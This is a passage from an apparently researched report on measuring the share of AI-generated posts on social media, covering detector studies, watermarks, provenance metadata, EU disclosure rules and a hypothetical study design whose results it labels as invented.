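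Wu and colleagues' data show how much the second possibility could matter. They used Open Pangram, which sorts text into four classes from human-written to AI-generated. They also ran it on 109,355 LinkedIn posts from before ChatGPT:

| | Posts from 2012 to 2022 | Posts from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written class | 41.9% | 15.3% |
| Two classes in between | 51.5% | 61.5% |
| AI-generated class | 6.6% | 23.2% |

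Counting only the top class and correcting for the old posts gives a lower bound of (23.2 − 6.6) / (100 − 6.6), or about 18%.

The bottom class, human-written, contains 15.3% of recent posts and gives a very different estimate. If 41.9% of human posts land there, and no AI-edited or AI-generated ones do, then 15.3 / 41.9 = 37% of recent posts are wholly human and the other 63% had some help from AI. If any AI-edited or AI-generated posts were classed as human-written, the share with AI help would be higher than 63%.

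The 63% figure is much less reliable than the 18% figure because the detector classified only 41.9% of human posts as human-written, which makes it a poor test of whether a person wrote a post alone. If LinkedIn users now write in a more polished style and the detector classifies only 20% of their unaided posts as human-written, the estimated AI share falls to about 24%. The old posts also came from a different data supplier, and 47% of them were under 50 words, compared with 29% of the recent ones, so the two samples may differ in other ways.

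The same uncertainty applies to Originality.ai's 81%. In Wu and colleagues' data, 85% of recent posts are not classified as human-written, but neither are 58% of the posts from before ChatGPT. Interpreting the 81% requires knowing what share of LinkedIn posts from before ChatGPT the same detector flags.

Pangram labelled 23.9% of the long articles that users post on X as AI-generated and another 22.9% as mixed, so its estimate of the AI-generated share is about a quarter or nearly half, depending on whether the definition includes mixed articles.

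### Reddit and the strict threshold

To avoid false positives, La Cava and colleagues counted a Reddit comment as AI-generated only if the detector Fast-DetectGPT gave it a probability of at least 0.99. By that rule, AI text was rare between 2022 and 2024. The highest monthly shares were 8.5% on a forum for teenagers, 7.7% on one about men's fashion and 6.3% on one for science questions. The share on the politics forum never exceeded 1.3%. About 2% of active users posted all of the flagged comments.

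Lowering the detector's threshold from 0.99 to 0.95 doubled the estimate. The detector's error rates on these comments are unknown, so the additional flagged comments could be AI-generated or human-written. The data start in January 2022, and the first ten months could have served as a control, but La Cava and colleagues report the flagged shares without subtracting the share flagged in those months.

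A control would have mattered most for the highest peak, 8.5% on the teenagers' forum, because the detector was already flagging comments there before ChatGPT came out. La Cava and colleagues read some of these comments and found unpunctuated, repetitive text, which they attribute to older text generators. Teenagers repeatedly pasting the same phrase seem at least as likely an explanation, since Fast-DetectGPT flags predictable text. The 8.5% may be partly false positives, despite the strict threshold.

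An earlier comparison by Sun and colleagues covered January 2022 to July 2024. According to La Cava and colleagues' summary, it found that about 2.5% of Reddit posts and roughly 40% of contributions on Medium and Quora were AI-generated. These figures are now dated. Pangram and GPTZero put Medium at around 30% in 2026, but this doesn't show that the share fell, because Sun and colleagues used a different detector on a different sample.

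### Images, videos and profile pictures

Text detectors can't judge images, and far fewer measurements exist for images than for text. La Cava and colleagues cite crowdsourced data suggesting that AI images made up under 0.5% of Reddit's image posts through late 2023. The figure excludes AI images that users took for real, and image generators have improved greatly since then.

Platforms label some AI-generated images and videos, but counting the labels would undercount the content. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* describes a March 2026 test of these labels by the publication Indicator. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled every image and video from OpenAI's models, but significant gaps remained elsewhere. A test like this measures how much AI content the labels catch, which can be used to correct the count. If a platform labels 2% of its videos as AI-generated and labels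 40% of AI test uploads, the true share would be about 5%, provided it rarely labels real videos by mistake. But the 40% would depend on which generators the testers used.

Outsiders can sample videos at random on at least some platforms. Every YouTube video has an 11-character identifier, so a researcher can generate identifiers at random and keep those that lead to a public video. This sample can include videos that no feed recommends. Suppose there were a million possible identifiers, and a researcher tested 10,000 and found 50 videos. Since 0.5% of the tested identifiers are in use, about 5,000 videos exist. If 5 of the 50 are AI-made, the AI share is about 10%, with a 95% interval from 3% to 22%.

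YouTube has so many possible video identifiers that almost every guess fails, so researchers look for ways to test many at once. TikTok's identifiers contain the upload time, which lets researchers search for videos from a chosen moment. With either platform, someone still has to decide which of the sampled videos are AI-made. A random sample also consists mostly of videos that hardly anyone watches, so it is a poor guide to how much AI-generated video people see.

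Two studies from 2024 counted AI-generated faces among Twitter's profile pictures. Yang, Singh and Menczer looked for faces from one popular type of generator, which always put the eyes in the same position. They estimated that between 0.021% and 0.044% of active accounts had such a face, or around 10,000 accounts a day. Their method would miss most faces from newer generators, which place the eyes less predictably. Ricker and colleagues examined nearly 15 million profile pictures and classified 0.052% as AI-generated, about 1 in 1,900. Fake accounts can also use stolen photographs, so neither figure is a good measure of how many accounts are fake.

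### Which platforms have a defensible figure

The best evidence is for LinkedIn. Wu and colleagues' lower bound is 18% for posts of at least 50 words up to February 2026, corrected for false positives on old posts. The companies' later figures of 30% to 42% are plausible but lack this correction. On Reddit, every recent estimate of the AI share of posts and comments together is around 5% or less, though the share for top-level posts is well above that.

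For X, Medium and Substack, the only current figures come from Pangram's and GPTZero's own users. For Facebook, they come only from GPTZero's users. GPTZero's 5% for YouTube covers written text such as comments, not videos. Neither company scanned Instagram or TikTok, where most posts are pictures or videos, and no figure here covers them.

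## Where could a ground truth come from?

Researchers can use text from before ChatGPT as known human writing, but they have no comparable supply of AI text that people published. Evidence of which published text is AI-generated may exist in the records of AI companies and platforms, and in the marks that AI systems add to their output.

### Logs and watermarks

*Detecting AI fingerprints* (Srinivasan, 2024) describes a database of everything a model has generated that people could search for a given text. Researchers could look up a random sample of posts in it and find AI text that no detector recognises. They would miss reworded text, output from other companies' models, and output from open models, which anyone can run on their own computer. The database would also store private conversations, and no large provider appears to offer outsiders such a database for text. The chat histories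 that workers donated to Sehgal and colleagues are a small, voluntary version of this.

A watermark puts evidence that a text is AI-generated in the text itself. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a model often has several equally suitable choices for the next word and normally uses a random number to pick one. A watermarking model instead uses a secret key and the preceding few words. Anyone with the key can check whether a text's words match the choices the key would have produced.

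Suppose a simplified watermark uses a key to choose between two suitable words at 100 places in a text. A person who doesn't know the key will match its choices about 50 times, and only about 1% of human texts will match 62 times or more. An unedited watermarked text matches all 100 times. Suppose someone then replaces a quarter of the words at random. If each choice depends on the four words before it, the choice remains detectable only when all five words are unchanged, which happens 0.75⁵ = 24% of the time. The text then matches about 24 times because of the watermark and 38 times by chance, for a total of 62, so a threshold of 62 detects only about half of such texts.

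OpenAI's test results show a similar weakness. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of texts, its detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). Detection was much worse for mathematical passages because they leave less choice of words.

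For estimating prevalence, a watermark has a big advantage over an ordinary detector, because its false-positive rate should stay about the same as human writing changes. People who pick up a chatbot's vocabulary don't pick up the secret key behind its watermark. The miss rate still depends on how much the text is edited. Suppose a provider's watermark detector flags 5% of the long posts on a platform and has a false-positive rate of 1%. The Rogan-Gladen formula gives a true share of 4.3% if the detector catches 95% of that provider's text, and 25% if it catches 17%. Either figure covers only that provider's text, because each provider has its own key.

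A watermark also doesn't separate AI-generated from AI-edited text. Claude's translation of a person's essay carries the watermark because Claude chose every word, while an essay that Claude only proofread may have too few changed words for the watermark to be detected.

| Watermark | Where it applies | Who can check for it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude text | Supported models, worldwide | Approved organisations, including independent researchers |
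| OpenAI text | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU, from October 2026; elsewhere only if a business customer using the API switches it on | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
| SynthID in images, video and audio | Media from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao | Anyone who signs in, but not in bulk |

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the models that support watermarking, including some released before the watermark existed. Text those models wrote before they had the watermark remains unmarked, so watermarks can't help identify most of the AI text from 2023 to 2025.

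Watermarks may be most useful for testing other detectors. A post with a Claude watermark was almost certainly written or edited by AI, and somebody chose to publish it. Researchers could collect 500 such posts and measure the share that Pangram flags, which would estimate its sensitivity on real posts instead of on a benchmark. The estimate would probably be somewhat too high, because editing that removes a watermark can also hide a text from Pangram.

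For images, Google opened its SynthID detector to the public on 6 October 2026. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the site limits daily use and bans automated bulk checks, so a researcher with a large sample would need separate permission. Google says that more than 180 billion pieces of content carry a SynthID watermark (*Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*, gen-ai.news, 2026). That figure counts what people and companies made, which may be far more than they posted.

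### Metadata and disclosure

C2PA is an open standard for attaching a signed record of a file's origin and edits. It can identify human work as well as AI work, since some cameras sign their photographs. But the record is optional, and screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads to websites remove it, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A missing record is therefore almost no evidence of whether an image on social media is AI-generated. TikTok joined the standard's steering committee in July 2026, but estimating the amount of AI content from these records would still require knowing what share of AI images keep them after upload.

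People rarely disclose AI use voluntarily. The company Resemble AI checked roughly 37,000 advertising files on Facebook and Instagram and flagged 3,379 of them, about one in 11, as containing AI media. Only 2 of the flagged files disclosed it (Rijo, 2026, *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*). An analyst who counted disclosures would have found only 2 AI files. Even if half of the flags were wrong, the disclosure rate would be about 0.1%.

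Scaling up from so few disclosures doesn't work either. When 2 disclosures are expected, chance alone could easily produce none or 5, and the estimate would change in proportion.

Platforms are trying to raise these rates. In December 2026, Instagram made creators more responsible for labeling AI images and videos (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). X is testing automatic labels for posts (Hutchinson, 2026, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*). An automatic label is a detector's output, so researchers would have to measure its errors as they would any other detector's.

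### The EU's marking rules

Much of the recent progress on watermarks comes from Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) reports that an amending law gave systems already on the market four more months. That grace period ended on 2 December 2026, and providers who don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

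A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), the code's drafters set a threshold of 200 tokens, roughly 150 words, because watermarking can harm the quality of shorter texts. The threshold is a serious limit for social media, where most posts are shorter. People who want to hide their AI use can also rewrite the text or run an open model with no watermark.

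### What platforms know

Platforms hold sign-up details, device and login records, and payment data for accounts that buy advertising or subscriptions. These records could show that one person controls 300 accounts, or that software publishes an account's posts on a schedule. They wouldn't show whether a person with one ordinary account pasted in a chatbot's answer, or that one operator runs many accounts if each account has its own phone.

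Outsiders can't check how well companies use these records. Moore argued in 2023 for regular, independent audits of user accounts. The EU's Digital Services Act has since made the largest platforms pay for yearly independent audits, but these test whether a platform obeys the act, not whether its bot count is right. Platforms must also publish how many EU users they have every six months. They may leave bots out of this count if they can do so without extra tracking, but they don't have to.

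The act's rules on data access are more promising. Article 40 lets researchers study public data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and since 29 October 2025 vetted researchers have also been able to apply to national regulators for internal data. The research has to concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger its security or trade secrets, and it might well do so if researchers request the signals it uses to catch bots. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

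### Planting known items

Researchers can also create a ground truth by mixing known AI texts or accounts into the material a detector scans and counting how many it finds. Suppose they plant 200 AI posts and the detector flags 50, a sensitivity of 25%. If it also correctly flags 3,000 other posts, the estimated total is 3,000 / 0.25 = 12,000 AI posts, not counting the planted ones. Sampling error alone gives the sensitivity a 95% interval of about 19% to 31%, so the total could be between about 9,700 and 15,800.

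This assumes that the planted posts are as easy to detect as the AI posts already on the platform. Suppose 100 of the planted posts came from simple prompts and the detector found 45 of them, while the other 100 imitated particular users and it found 5. The platform would then have 3,000 / 0.45, or about 6,700, AI posts if they all came from simple prompts, and 3,000 / 0.05, or 60,000, if they all imitated particular users. The figure of 12,000 is right only if the real mix is half and half, so researchers should report the detection rate for each kind of planted post separately.

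Planting AI posts on a live platform also deceives people. To study persuasion, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Some comments were written as if by a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor, and the researchers used a second model to guess users' age, gender and politics from their past posts. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. When its moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, users were angry, Reddit threatened legal action and the researchers agreed not to publish the results.

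Reddit said it had caught many of the accounts, which is the kind of result researchers look for in a planting study. But they can usually test a text detector without involving users, by adding AI posts to a saved copy of the platform's data. A detector that relies on followers, replies and login times is harder to test this way because planted accounts in a saved copy have no real history. Testing it properly would take the platform's cooperation and users who have agreed to take part.

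### A combined study

The following design would combine these sources. All its results are invented.

The population is every public post of at least 50 words that EU users of one platform published in a given week. A post counts as AI-generated if a model wrote more than half of its words. Under a data-access request, the platform draws 2,000 of these posts at random from its own records, which avoids the gaps in data collected by crawls and browser extensions.

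To get the planted items, researchers recruit users who agree to write that week's posts in an editor that logs every change, like the one Dycke and colleagues used. The users publish what they would have published anyway, so nobody is deceived. The researchers pick 200 posts that people wrote alone and 200 that a model mostly wrote, and mix them into the sample without telling the checkers which they are.

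The checkers use the providers' watermark detectors, the account's login and device records, a commercial text detector, and readers with long experience of AI text. They also use records of whether people typed their posts or pasted them in, if the platform's app keeps them. They label a post AI or human only when strong evidence supports the label, and otherwise leave it unresolved.

| | Confirmed AI | Confirmed human | Unresolved | Total |
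|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted AI posts | 140 | 0 | 60 | 200 |
| Planted human posts | 0 | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| Random sample | 280 | 1,360 | 360 | 2,000 |

The random sample alone gives bounds on the AI share. If every unresolved post is human, the share is 280 / 2,000 = 14%. If every one is AI-generated, it is 640 / 2,000 = 32%. These bounds hold even if the planted posts don't resemble the real ones, as long as the confirmed labels are right. The checkers confirmed none of the 400 planted posts wrongly, but their error rate could still be about 1.5% for each kind of post, so either bound could be off by about a percentage point, before sampling error.

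The planted posts narrow the range. The checkers confirmed 70% of the planted AI posts, so 14% / 0.70 = 20% of the sample is AI-generated, with a 95% interval of roughly 17% to 23%. They confirmed 85% of the planted human posts, so 68% / 0.85 = 80% of the sample is human, which gives a second estimate of 20% AI-generated. If the two estimates had differed by more than chance could explain, at least one planted set would have been unlike the real posts, and the researchers should have reported only the bounds.

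Agreement between the two estimates doesn't prove both sets are typical. People who run covert networks of accounts won't volunteer, and their posts may be harder to confirm as AI than the volunteers' posts, which would make the 20% estimate too low. The upper bound of 32% includes these posts if the checkers leave them unresolved, but not if the checkers confirm them as human. An operator could have a script type each post with pauses and corrections, so a typing record alone shouldn't be enough to confirm that a person wrote a post.
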